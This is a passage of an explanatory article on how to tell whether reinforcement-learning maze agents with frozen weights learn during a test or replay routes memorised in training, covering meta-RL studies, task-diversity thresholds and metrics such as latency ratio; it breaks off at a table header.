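# Telling memorised routes from test-time learning in reinforcement-learning agents

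## Fixed routes and test-time learning: what each would mean

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings and acts, and some outcomes give it a numerical reward. A training procedure adjusts the agent so that its later actions earn more reward. Researchers often use mazes to test whether such agents can adapt to a place they were not trained in.

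An agent is tested in a maze made of a 5 × 5 grid of rooms, with the start and goal in opposite corners. It reaches the goal in twelve steps without entering a dead end. Training may have included this very maze, in which case the agent may be repeating a path it has walked thousands of times. It may have spent the last few minutes in the maze and found the goal on an earlier run. Or the maze may happen to suit a crude habit, such as keeping to the left-hand wall. A tester who has only the score cannot tell these cases apart. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, warn that in agents that follow a demonstrator, too, apparent learning during the test may be the replay of navigation routes memorised in training.

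### How a network with frozen weights can learn

The policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into its next action. A neural network computes that action using its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The experimenters freeze the weights for the test. If the policy used only the weights and the current observation, the agent would behave the same way every time it had the same view, regardless of what had happened earlier in the maze.

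Such a policy does poorly in mazes because the agent observes only part of its world at a time. Two junctions can look identical even though the goal is to the left of one and to the right of the other. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) give this as the reason agents under partial observation need memory. The memory state is whatever the agent carries from one step to the next. In a recurrent network, which feeds part of its output back in as input, it consists of the network's activations. In a transformer, it is the context, the record of past steps that the network uses at each decision. The memory state can change while the network's weights stay fixed.

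A task is one maze or world with its own layout, goal, rewards and any co-players (other agents or humans). An episode is the stretch of experience during which the task stays the same and the memory state is not reset. An attempt is one run from a start position to the goal within an episode. Papers use these words differently. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL2*, use "trial" for the whole stretch in one maze and "episode" for each run within it. Cook and colleagues do the reverse, following *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), and point this out in a footnote. A reader who misses the difference can misjudge an experiment. If the memory is reset after each "episode", the agent in the older usage started every run blank and could not have learnt from earlier ones, whereas in the newer usage it had all its runs in that maze to learn from.

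At every step, Duan and colleagues' network receives the new observation, its last action, the reward, and a flag that marks the end of an attempt. Its memory state carries over from one attempt to the next in the same maze, and training maximises the total reward across those attempts. Searching on the first attempt therefore increases the reward on the second, provided that the memory state holds what the search found. This is meta-reinforcement learning, in which a network trains on many tasks so that it learns to adapt within an episode.

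The agent was trained on 1,000 random combinations of layout and goal and tested on 1,000 others. In the small mazes, the average successful path fell from 52.4 steps on the first attempt to 39.1 on the second. The weights were the same on both attempts, so the improvement must have come through the agent's activations. Occasionally the agent lost track of the goal's position and had to search again.

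The effect can be much larger. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks kept out of training, set in a dark 8 × 8 room with a hidden key and a hidden door. For all but one of the designs they compared, the share of attempts in which the agent got through the door rose from about 15% on the first attempt to above 80% on the ninth. The exception was a version trained with its longer-term memory reset every 32 steps.

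### Five explanations for a short path

The simplest explanation is a fixed route, a path stored in the weights that the agent follows whatever it observes in the episode. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) produced something close to this in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*. Their agents could sense only their own movement and had to reach a given point in virtual replicas of real houses. One agent trained in a single environment with the same coordinate system throughout. It memorised the shortest paths and succeeded in 100% of runs in that environment and 0% in a new one. It held a collection of routes rather than one, since the start and goal varied and the agent received their coordinates, but it did not need to learn anything about the building during the test.

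An agent trained in hundreds of mazes may store a route for each. Before it can use the right one, it needs evidence of which maze it is in, such as a distinctive corner or an unexpected wall. Identifying the maze in this way is called task recognition. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports it as a hypothesis about early meta-reinforcement learning, whose agents did well only on tasks similar to their training tasks. Under this hypothesis, the network matches its history so far to the most similar training tasks and acts as if it were in one of them. An observer can mistake this for learning because the agent starts hesitantly and becomes more confident.

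An agent can follow a general habit without having stored any maze. In a maze without loops, an agent that keeps one hand on the wall will eventually pass through every room, and a standard search pattern, such as sweeping an open room row by row, will also find a goal eventually. When Wijmans and colleagues trained their agents across many houses, the agents spent most of their time near walls. In houses they had never entered, they reached the goal in 95.1% of runs, with a path-efficiency score of 62.9%, where 100% means always taking the shortest path. A hand-written wall-follower with advance knowledge of the better direction at each wall scored 46%, so wall-following explains only part of the agents' performance. The same agents failed almost completely when the researchers limited their memory to a single step. Still, a high success rate in new buildings does not by itself show that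 an agent learnt anything about them, because a habit can produce much of that success.

A narrow form of learning is possible when every training task uses the same walls and only the goal moves. The weights can then hold the map, and the agent has to learn only the goal's location during the episode. Wang and colleagues' dark room is close to this case, since the room is always an 8 × 8 grid and the agent has to find the key and door. The rise from 0.15 to 0.8 is good evidence that the agents learnt those locations, but not that they could learn the walls of an unfamiliar maze. Wang and colleagues had a separate benchmark for that, with hidden 15 × 15 mazes.

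The most demanding explanation is that the agent learns both the layout and the goal. This explanation is needed for the mazes of Duan and colleagues, where both were new, and for the random 10 × 10 mazes in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025). Agents in the 2025 study kept their memory state after reaching the goal and moved from roundabout paths to near-optimal ones, often with shortcuts around obstacles.

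Even a shorter second path does not show what the agent learnt from the first. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a distinction from the study of human navigation between a route, which is a familiar path between two places, and survey knowledge, which resembles a map and allows a traveller to plan new paths. An agent that repeats its first successful path without the dead ends may have learnt only a route, but this is still test-time learning. A route is "fixed" in the sense above if it came from training.

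The five explanations predict different behaviour:

| Explanation | Maze from training | New maze, first attempt | New maze, later attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed route | Direct from the first attempt | Wrong turns and collisions; success only by luck | No better |
| Task recognition | Direct after a short look around | Takes the route of whichever training maze seems closest | Better only as far as the resemblance goes |
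| General habit | Reliable but roundabout, every time | About as good as in a training maze | No better |
| Learns the goal, knows the map | One tidy search, then direct | Tidy search if only the goal is new; confusion if the walls are | Direct if only the goal is new; otherwise little better |
| Learns layout and goal | Search, then a shorter path, unless the weights already hold this maze | A long search | Shorter paths |

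The training-maze column is poor at distinguishing the explanations, because a capable learner may also have stored routes for the mazes it trained in. A direct walk through a familiar maze is therefore not evidence for or against its ability to learn. The new-maze columns distinguish the explanations better, but only if the tester records more than one attempt.

### A definition a tester can use

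An agent's behaviour shows test-time learning to the extent that it depends on facts about the task that the agent could have obtained only during the test episode.

The policy can be written so that these two sources stay apart:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid o_t, m_t), \qquad m_t = f_\theta(m_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}, r_t).$$

At step $t$ the agent draws its action $a_t$ from a distribution that depends on the current observation $o_t$ and the memory state $m_t$. The network updates the memory state from its previous value, the new observation, the last action and the reward $r_t$. Both steps use the weights $\theta$, which stay constant throughout the test. The weights and the starting memory state, which is the same for every task, hold everything the agent brings from training, while $m_t$ holds whatever it retains from earlier in the episode.

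The explanations differ in where the same information is stored. An agent following a fixed route needs only a count of the steps taken in $m_t$, and the count would be the same in any other maze. Under task recognition, $m_t$ holds something like the label "maze 417", and $\theta$ holds the matching route. A wall-following habit needs a few details from the episode in $m_t$, such as whether the last step ended in a collision, but these go out of date within moments and carry no lasting information about the goal. An agent that already knows the map has the walls in $\theta$ and the goal's location in $m_t$. An agent that learns the whole maze during the episode has both in $m_t$.

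This can be tested by keeping the weights and the current observation fixed, replacing the memory state with one built up in a different maze, and seeing whether the action changes. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, regard this kind of comparison as the decisive test of in-context reinforcement learning, the common name for meta-reinforcement learning when the weights stay frozen. They add that the action must also change in the direction that the evidence in memory supports, so that the agent gets more reward when its memory holds better information about the current task. Wang and colleagues ran a version of this experiment in their dark room. When they replaced the agent's memory in one task with its memory from another, its next attempt tended to go to the key position from that other task.

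However, the swap cannot distinguish recognition from learning. If memory holds only the label "maze 417", replacing it with "maze 52" will change the route just as replacing a learnt map would. To tell the two apart, the tester needs the other half of the definition, that training could not have supplied the facts, and this requires a maze that is new in the relevant way. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that when an agent with frozen weights improves on test tasks drastically different from its training tasks, memorised training tasks cannot be the cause, and the only plausible explanation left is some learning process inside the network. The argument is sound where the tasks really are that different, but a new maze from the generator that produced the training mazes may not be different enough.

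### What depends on the answer

Calling an agent adaptable is a prediction about how it will perform in environments where nobody has tested it. Wijmans and colleagues' single-environment agent performed perfectly in the environment where it was trained but failed every time elsewhere. Anyone who had tested it only in its training environment would have wrongly predicted perfect performance in the others.

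The explanations also lead to different failures after deployment. If warehouse staff move a rack overnight, a delivery robot with a fixed route drives into it. One that relies on task recognition may mistake the altered building for another it trained in and follow that building's route, which could be worse. One that follows walls arrives late. A robot that learns loses time on its first trip and recovers on the next, but its later behaviour depends on what it meets on site, so tests before release cover less of that behaviour.

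Run and Ding caution against the opposite mistake, which is to blame a lack of capacity when a frozen network fails after the reward changes. Its training may never have included a case where old evidence no longer applied, or the evaluation may have favoured memorisation.

### Recognition is also inference

The five explanations are matters of degree, because recognising a known maze already means drawing a conclusion from evidence. Run and Ding give a formula that covers recognition and learning alike. Let $\xi$ stand for a possible task and $b_t(\xi)$ for the agent's degree of belief, at step $t$, that it is in that task. Then

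$$b_t(\xi) \propto p(\xi) \prod p_\xi(o', r \mid o, a),$$

where $p(\xi)$ is the belief before the episode starts and the product runs over the steps recorded in memory. Each factor is the probability that task $\xi$ would have produced the next observation $o'$ and reward $r$ that the agent in fact received after taking action $a$ at observation $o$. A corridor that turns out to be blocked lowers the belief in every maze where it should be open. A network need not calculate any of this explicitly, but successful adaptation requires something with the same effect.

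What the agent can learn then depends largely on its starting belief $p(\xi)$, which comes from training. If that belief puts all its probability on one maze, no observation can shift it, and the agent in effect has a fixed route. If the probability is spread over only the 1,000 training mazes, the result is task recognition, and the agent can never infer a new maze. To learn new mazes, an agent needs a starting belief that gives some probability to layouts it has never met.

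Picking one maze out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, or ten yes-or-no questions. A 5 × 5 grid with exactly one path between any two rooms has 557,568,000 possible layouts, so identifying an arbitrary one takes about 29 bits, and the goal's position adds four or five more. There are many intermediate cases, such as an agent that recognises familiar stretches of corridor and pieces them together into a maze it has never seen.

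The same boundary is blurred in language models. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) gave models such as GPT-3 a handful of labelled examples and had them label a new one. Even when the example labels were assigned at random, the models did better than chance, because they could recognise the task from the texts and the set of labels. This ability hardly improved with larger models or more examples. Pan and colleagues then replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so that the models could get the mapping only from the examples, and performance rose with both model size and the number of examples. Yet they concede that even this result might come from matching new patterns to concepts acquired in training, which would possibly make it "an advanced form" of task recognition.

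The same doubt will apply to most maze results. A claim of test-time learning is easier to check when it specifies the fact the agent is supposed to have learnt, such as which room holds the goal, which doorway is blocked, or the order in which several goals give reward.

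## Why training can produce memorised routes that look like adaptation

Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. Reaching the goal earns the same reward whether the agent searched for it or already had the route in its weights, but searching takes time. In many training set-ups, an agent with a memorised route therefore earns more than one that learns the route by searching.

### What a search costs

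Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps. The agent earns a reward of 1 each time it reaches the goal, and the environment then puts it back at the start. The shortest path takes 10 steps, and an agent that does not know where the goal is needs 40 steps to find it. If the goal stays in the same place throughout training, an agent with the route stored in its weights reaches it ten times and scores 10. An agent that has to find the goal again in every episode spends 40 steps reaching it the first time and has time to reach it six more times, so it scores 7. Training will therefore push the agent towards storing the route, because that earns more reward.

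Now suppose the goal is equally likely to be in any of four places, and nothing at the start of an episode shows which one. A fixed route to one of them scores 10 in a quarter of the episodes and 0 in the rest, an average of 2.5, while the learner still scores 7.

More generally, let $T$ be the length of the episode, $d$ the length of the shortest path, $s$ the time a search takes, and $p$ the probability that a given fixed route leads to the goal. The fixed route earns $pT/d$ on average and the learner earns $1 + (T-s)/d$, provided the episode is long enough for the search. The fixed route therefore pays better when

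$$p > 1 - \frac{s-d}{T}.$$

With the numbers above, the break-even point is 0.7. Four possible goal positions are thus no guarantee of learning. If one of them holds the goal in 80% of training episodes, a fixed route to it averages 8 and beats the learner. The length of the episode matters too:

| Steps in the episode | Fixed route, goal always in one place | Learner | Fixed route, goal in one of four places |
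|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 97 | 25 |

A stored route outperforms test-time learning at every episode length when the goal never moves, although its lead shrinks to 3% in long episodes. If the goal can be in any of four places, learning does better only in episodes longer than 40 steps.

If each of the four positions has its own wall colour, visible from the start, an agent with four stored routes scores 10. Even if it has to walk five steps to see the colour, it still has time for nine arrivals. This agent goes to different places in different episodes, responds to what it observes, and is nearly always right. In the training mazes it looks more adaptable than the agent that really learns, because it never has to search.

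### Cues that reveal the task

Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, describe the memorisation problem in prediction, where a network receives a few labelled examples from a task and must then label a new input from the same task. If the new input alone reveals which task it belongs to, the network can reach a low training error while ignoring the examples.

In one task, a network had to judge how far an object on a table had turned from a reference position. Each object had its own reference position, which a picture of the object did not show, so for an unfamiliar object the network had to work it out from the examples. But there were only 50 training objects, so a network could learn to recognise each one and store its reference position. Some training runs produced networks that did this, and others produced networks that used the examples. The memorising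 networks had lower training error, so a developer who chose the run with the best training score would have chosen a memorising network.

Yin and colleagues define complete memorisation as

$$I(\hat{y}^*; \mathcal{D} \mid x^*, \theta) = 0,$$

where $\hat{y}^*$ is the network's answer, $\mathcal{D}$ the examples, $x^*$ the new input and $\theta$ what the network learnt in training. $I$ stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The equation means that, for a given input and given weights, changing the examples would not change the answer. For a maze agent, the corresponding result would be that swapping its memory state never changes its next action.

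The usual precaution against memorisation is to make the training tasks mutually exclusive, so that no single function can solve them all without using the examples. In the standard test on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, the network is given one example each of 20 characters, with labels that the experimenters reshuffle for every task. When Yin and colleagues instead gave each character a permanent label, a standard meta-learning method called MAML labelled only 7.8% of new characters correctly, where guessing would give 5%. The same method reached 83.3% when they added a penalty on the information stored in the weights of the part of the network that could answer without the examples. In a separate task with objects, ordinary weight decay, which discourages large weights throughout the network, helped much less than this penalty.

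Mazes are mutually exclusive in this sense if the same first view calls for different moves in different mazes. Wall textures, colours, or a start position and heading unique to each maze break this condition, because the first observation then labels the maze. Yin and colleagues tested the effect of such a label by having networks predict a wave from a few of its points. The networks did this easily, but when an input giving the wave's height was added, both of the methods they tried ignored the points and did badly on new waves. Colours that stay the same from task to task while the goal moves don't break the condition, because they are only landmarks.

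Removing such cues can take a lot of work. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) describes designing mutually exclusive tasks as laborious and highly dependent on the problem. In a grid maze, it is fairly easy to paint every wall grey and randomise the start, but the agent may still be able to identify the maze from the length of the first corridor.

Mutual exclusivity stops an agent from succeeding if it ignores its memory, but not if it relies on task recognition. This limit matters more for mazes than for labelling pictures. An agent that relies on task recognition acts on what it has observed, so this is not complete memorisation by Yin and colleagues' definition. Whether training produces such an agent depends largely on how many mazes it would have to store.

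### How many training tasks are enough

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, varied the number of tasks over a wide range. They made each task from a standard set of handwritten digit images by mixing the pixels according to a random rule and shuffling the labels. A transformer then saw a series of labelled images from one task and had to label the next. They measured learning as the transformer's accuracy at the end of the series minus its accuracy at the beginning.

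With few training tasks, accuracy barely changed during the series of images, because the network had memorised the tasks and did well from the first image. With more tasks, accuracy rose during the series, but only on tasks from training. The network was recognising those tasks, but its accuracy rose just as it would have if the network had been learning them. Accuracy also rose on new tasks, even on pictures of clothing, but only with at least 8,192 training tasks.

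Accuracy also depended on the type of image in the new task. After 99 examples, the network trained on digits was 73.7% accurate on new digit tasks, 62.2% on clothing pictures, and 19.4% on small colour photographs, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose a problem simple enough to calculate what a perfect recogniser and a perfect learner would each do. Every task had a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The network saw up to 16 examples, each consisting of an input $x$ and a noisy output $y$ close to $w \cdot x$, and had to predict the next output. Training used a fixed set of $M$ such lists. The perfect recogniser averages the training lists, giving more weight to those that fit the examples seen so far:

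$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \beta_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad \beta_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

$\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and the weights $\beta_i$ add up to 1. The formula is Bayesian inference with a prior that includes only the training tasks. The perfect learner uses ridge regression, which fits a new list to the examples while keeping its values small, and works equally well for lists outside the training set.

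With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the recogniser and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, its behaviour moved closer to ridge regression. For the larger of the two networks, the effect of extra training data from the same tasks changed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Extra data made the network more like the recogniser below that point and more like the learner above it. A developer who trains an agent for longer on the same mazes could therefore make it more like either one, depending on how many mazes there are.

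When the smaller network trained on 1,024 tasks or fewer, its predictions came closest to ridge regression partway through training and then moved away. An earlier version of an agent may therefore do better in new mazes than the finished one.

These results complicate the explanation based on reward. For any finite set of training tasks, the recogniser has the lowest possible training error, so a network that learns new tasks has not fully minimised that error. Raventós and colleagues note that, above the turning point, the network does better on new tasks but has a slightly higher training error than the recogniser. With enough training tasks this difference is small, and training apparently finds the general solution more easily. The results also mean that a network's effective starting belief can be broader than its list of training tasks.

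*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) supports the general pattern. It compares transformers with a memorising predictor and a generalising one, in linear regression and in a problem about balls in urns. Under a range of training conditions, transformers trained on more varied tasks behaved less like the memorising predictor and more like the generalising one. The effect is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one set-up, but both are prediction problems, in which the network does not have to search for its own evidence.

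Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment closer to mazes in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many separate tasks and recorded its progress from beginner to expert. They then trained a transformer to predict each action in these records from the preceding steps, which spanned several attempts. In one environment, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a 9 × 9 room, which gives 6,561 possible tasks. Transformers trained on 1, 9 or 18 of these tasks did not improve on test tasks. Those trained on 37, 75 or 151 improved somewhat, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 did best.

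These thresholds do not carry over between problems. The key-and-door agent needed far fewer tasks than the networks of Kirsch and colleagues, but it had only two positions to learn in a room that never changed. Another thousand key positions would have created more tasks without varying the walls. A developer who wants an agent to learn layouts has to vary the layouts, either by hand or with a method such as automatic domain randomisation, which adjusts the variation during training.

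### Capacity and chance

A larger network can store more routes. A twelve-step route with four possible moves at each step takes at most 24 bits, so routes for 1,000 mazes take at most 24,000 bits, plus whatever the network needs to tell the mazes apart. Even at one bit per weight, the routes would fit in 24,000 weights, which is a tiny network by current standards. Lack of space will rarely stop an agent from memorising a training set of that size.

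Results differ on whether larger networks therefore learn less. Raventós and colleagues found that adding layers or widening them raised the number of training tasks a network needed before it generalised. Their smaller network switched to generalising at about 2,900 tasks. Kirsch and colleagues found that only large networks generalised to new tasks, and only when given enough training tasks. These findings can both hold if extra weights make room for both memorising and generalising, and the number of training tasks determines which one the network learns. Kirsch and colleagues also found that the size of the memory state limited learning more than the number of weights did. An agent with many weights and a small memory state can store many routes from training but little of what it observes during the test.

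An agent's memory can be too short for it to learn at test time. If the agent has forgotten the first attempt by the time the second begins, training cannot teach it to use what it found in the first. Laskin and colleagues saw the first signs of learning only when the context was about one attempt long, and they needed a context of two to four attempts for near-optimal learning.

Memorising is also easier in a deterministic world, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. An agent there can succeed by replaying a fixed list of actions, without observing its surroundings. In *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2024) compared their transformer with a program that stored each situation in an expert's demonstration and the action the expert took. They point out that such a program acts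 as an oracle in a deterministic world, so they made their test games unpredictable by sometimes repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The program then had no stored action for some situations, and the transformer outperformed it. They also report that training in unpredictable worlds improved the transformer's learning of new tasks.

If such repeats happen with a probability of 10% at each step, only about 35% of ten-step runs avoid them entirely. Some repeats are harmless because the route continues in the same direction, but many will put an agent that follows a memorised list of actions permanently off course. An agent that has memorised the right move for each position can continue from wherever a repeat leaves it. Random repeats therefore help detect memorised action lists, but not this second kind of memorisation.

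### Episodes too short for learning to pay

*Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) shows that memorising can be the best available strategy rather than a fault in the training, even where the agent would gain a great deal from knowing more about its task.

Their simplest case is a choice between two levers. One always pays 0. The other has an average payoff $\mu$, drawn at the start of each episode from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$. Individual payoffs scatter around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma_l$. The agent has $T$ pulls in total and can spend the first $n$ on finding out about the uncertain lever. The best number maximises

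$$-n + \mathbb{E}\big[(T-n)\,\mu\; p(\hat{\mu} > 0)\big],$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is the agent's estimate after those pulls. The first term is the average cost of trying the uncertain lever, and the second is what the agent can expect to earn afterwards by choosing it whenever the estimate is positive.

If $\sigma_p = 1$, the uncertain lever is the better one in about 16% of episodes. Averaged over all episodes, knowing $\mu$ would add about 0.083 to the payoff of each remaining pull, while a trial pull loses 1. So even if a single pull revealed $\mu$ exactly, the agent would need about twelve more pulls to make up that loss. With noisy payoffs it needs several trial pulls, so the episode has to be even longer.

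The calculation gives two regimes with a sharp boundary between them. In the learning regime, the best agent explores and then chooses a lever. In the other, it always pulls the safe lever, either because the uncertain lever is rarely better or because it is often better but the agent cannot find out in time. Longer episodes enlarge the learning regime. Recurrent networks trained by meta-reinforcement learning reproduced both regimes, and the boundary moved with episode length much as the theory predicts.

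When learning was only slightly better than the alternative, the outcome also depended on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks on such a problem, varying only their random starting conditions. Some networks explored, while others never tried the uncertain lever. A single trained agent is therefore weak evidence about what a training method produces, and an average over several can describe behaviour that none of them shows.

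Similar behaviour appeared in a 6 × 6 grid with three rewards. The smallest was in the same place in every training episode, the medium one could be in any of five places, and the largest could be in any of eleven places farther away. The agent could not see the rewards, and it went back to the start after finding one. When training episodes lasted around 10 steps, the agent walked to the small reward again and again. With somewhat longer episodes it searched for the medium reward, and with episodes of around 50 steps it searched for the largest. Once it had found the largest reward, it took a shorter path back to it.

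Agents trained in short episodes did increasingly badly by comparison when the test episode lasted 100 steps. They had time to learn but kept following the stored route, so a long test cannot make up for short training. Conversely, agents that had learnt the location of a large reward would look like memorisers to anyone who watched only the end of the episode, because they switched to the small, fixed reward when too few steps remained to reach the large one.

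Yin and colleagues treat ignoring the evidence as a failure of training, whereas Lange and Sprekeler hold that it can be the correct solution to the training problem. These views can both be true of the same agent, because a route that was optimal under the training conditions is useless in a building with different walls.

### The Dark Room, and a model trained only on experts

Training on demonstrations can produce the same result as training on reward. Laskin and colleagues trained one transformer on whole learning histories and another only on the behaviour of experts that had finished learning. Both had the same architecture, with a memory spanning several attempts. The main test used the Dark Room, a 9 × 9 grid in which the agent observes its own coordinates but not the goal. Each attempt starts from the centre and lasts 20 steps, and the agent receives a reward whenever it is on the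 goal square.

The transformer trained on learning histories improved from attempt to attempt until it was close to optimal. The expert-only model's performance stayed flat or got worse, both here and in two harder worlds. Laskin and colleagues explain that an expert never has to search. The model had seen only agents that went straight to the goal, so its training data contained no examples of the searching it needed to do first in the test.

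That explains why the model failed to explore, but not what it did instead. An online critic of the paper has guessed that it picks a goal position from training and keeps walking to it even when no reward comes. This is plausible because every expert run reached its goal, so the model could not learn what to do when a reward fails to appear. The guess is unconfirmed, since the reward curves do not show where the agent went.

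Two other experiments in the paper give conflicting evidence about whether the expert-only model relies on what it memorised in training. In one, the agent chose among ten levers, and during training the reward was usually under an odd-numbered one. The expert-only model did better than chance in tests that followed the same pattern, as it would if it had stored a preference for odd levers. In the other, set in the Dark Room, Laskin and colleagues filled the model's memory with runs by a partly trained agent before letting the model act. The expert-only model improved slightly and then stayed at about the level of those runs, whether they were poor or good. A model that always walked to one stored position would have scored the same whatever was in its memory. The model may imitate the behaviour in its memory when there is some, and fall back on positions from training when there is none.

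The comparison shows that a suitable architecture and a long memory are not enough for test-time learning, because both models had them and only one improved. But the successful model may not have learnt a general method of reinforcement learning. The same critic argued that an agent could succeed in the Dark Room simply by wandering until it finds a reward, then going back to where it last got one. Such an agent would still be learning at test time, but only the goal's position.

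To test the guess about the expert-only model, one would record its path over many unrewarded attempts, starting with an empty memory. The room has only 81 squares, and a large share may have been goals in training, so passing over a former goal would be weak evidence. Repeated walks to the same unrewarded square would be much stronger evidence.

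## Measuring improvement from one attempt to the next

A total score for an episode combines the agent's first search for the goal with all its later trips there. Suppose three agents try the same maze in episodes of 1,200 steps, and each goes back to the start whenever it reaches the goal. A learner finds the goal at step 300 and then reaches it every 100 steps. A fixed-route agent repeats the same 100-step path throughout the episode. A recogniser looks around for 150 steps, identifies the maze as one from its training, and then repeats a stored 50-step route, so it reaches the goal at step 200 and every 50 steps after that. The learner has the lowest total, reaching the goal 10 times, compared with 12 for the fixed-route agent and 21 for the recogniser.

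An attempt curve plots performance, such as the number of steps to the goal, against attempt number. The fixed-route agent's curve is flat at 100 steps. The learner's falls from 300 to 100 on the second attempt, and the recogniser's falls from 200 to 50.

Some measures are totals in another form. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained language models on games such as Minesweeper and Wordle, then gave them three attempts at each of a set of unfamiliar mazes. They define regret after $T$ attempts as

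$$\mathrm{Reg}_T = T J^\star - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{e=1}^{T} G^{(e)}\Big],$$

where $G^{(e)}$ is the reward from attempt $e$ and $J^\star$ is the best average reward per attempt for an agent that already knows the maze. For a fixed number of attempts, regret is just the total score subtracted from a constant, so it hides learning equally well. Learning shows in how regret grows. An agent that has learnt the maze adds little regret on later attempts, while one that has learnt nothing keeps adding the same amount.

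### Latency ratio and distance inefficiency

The latency ratio compares the time an agent takes to reach the goal for the first time with the average time it takes to get back there. Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, write it as

$$\text{latency ratio} = \frac{(N-1)\,\tau_1}{\tau_N - \tau_1},$$

where $N$ is the number of arrivals and $\tau_i$ is the step at which the $i$-th one happens. The learner above scores 9 × 300 / 900 = 3, the fixed-route agent 11 × 100 / 1,100 = 1, and the recogniser 20 × 200 / 1,000 = 4. The highest ratio thus belongs to an agent that learnt nothing new about the maze.

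Distance inefficiency measures how direct the later trips are:

$$\text{distance inefficiency} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} d_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} p_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance the agent walks between arrival $i$ and the next one, and $p_i$ is the shortest possible distance for that trip. A score of 1 is perfect. The measure leaves out the first search, since an agent cannot be expected to take the shortest path to a goal it has not found. It also ignores time spent standing still or turning on the spot, so a hesitant agent can score well.

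If the shortest path in the example is 50 steps and every step covers the same distance, the three agents compare as follows:

| Agent | Arrivals | Steps to first arrival | Steps between later arrivals | Latency ratio | Distance inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 10 | 300 | 100 | 3 | 2 |
| Fixed route | 12 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| Recogniser | 21 | 200 | 50 | 4 | 1 |

Distance inefficiency cannot be used to distinguish the learner from the fixed-route agent, and the recogniser gets a perfect score on it. Neither measure depends on where the agent got its route. To find that out, a tester needs controls that erase the agent's memory or mazes from outside the training set. Dhiman and colleagues used both measures on such mazes.

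### Fixed goals and changing goals

In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained agents in 3D mazes from a first-person view. Two mazes were small (5 × 10 cells) and two were large (9 × 15). At each size, one maze kept the goal in the same place throughout training and testing. In the other, which had a comparable layout, the goal moved at the start of every episode and stayed there until the episode ended. In a fifth maze, shaped like a letter I, the goal was hidden in one of four alcoves. Each time an agent reached the goal, it restarted elsewhere and had to find its way back.

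The table gives the average time in seconds to the first arrival and to later ones, for an agent without memory and for a recurrent agent that also learnt to predict depth:

| Maze | No memory: first, later | Recurrent: first, later |
|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed goal | 8.8, 8.7 | 5.9, 5.4 |
| Large, fixed goal | 24.2, 22.9 | 10.9, 11.0 |
| I-shaped, changing goal | 9.3, 9.0 | 8.8, 2.5 |
| Small, changing goal | 11.0, 9.9 | 14.0, 7.1 |
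| Large, changing goal | 27.3, 28.2 | 15.4, 15.0 |

With a fixed goal, the recurrent agent was about as fast on its first trip as on later ones. The same design also scored above an expert human player in both fixed-goal mazes, so a high score accompanied a latency ratio near 1, as expected when the weights already hold the goal's position. Even the agent without memory reached 83% of the human score in the small fixed-goal maze. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that it either reacted to each view with a stored response or followed the walls, which they give as a reason for using changing goals.

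When the goal changed, the recurrent agent halved its time in the small maze and cut it by more than two thirds in the I-shaped one. The agent without memory barely improved in either, so the gain is unlikely to come from the mazes. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) reports a similar drop in an I-shaped maze, from about 100 steps before the first arrival to about 30 afterwards. These results are good evidence that the agents remembered where the goal was, but not that they could learn the walls of a new maze, because training and testing used the same layouts. In the I-shaped maze, an agent needed to remember only which of four alcoves held the goal.

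In the large changing-goal maze, the recurrent agent did not get faster, which Mirowski and colleagues attribute to the maze's size and difficulty. The times come from the highest-scoring agent of each design, chosen from 64 training runs with different settings, so they show what each design was capable of rather than its typical performance.

### Two runs in a random maze

Duan and colleagues changed the walls as well as the goal. In training, their agent had two attempts of up to 250 steps in each 5 × 5 maze. The tests went further, with up to five attempts and with 9 × 9 mazes, where an attempt could last 1,000 steps. The path lengths below are averages over successful attempts only:

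| Attempt | 5 × 5: steps | 5 × 5: success | 9 × 9: steps | 9 × 9: success |
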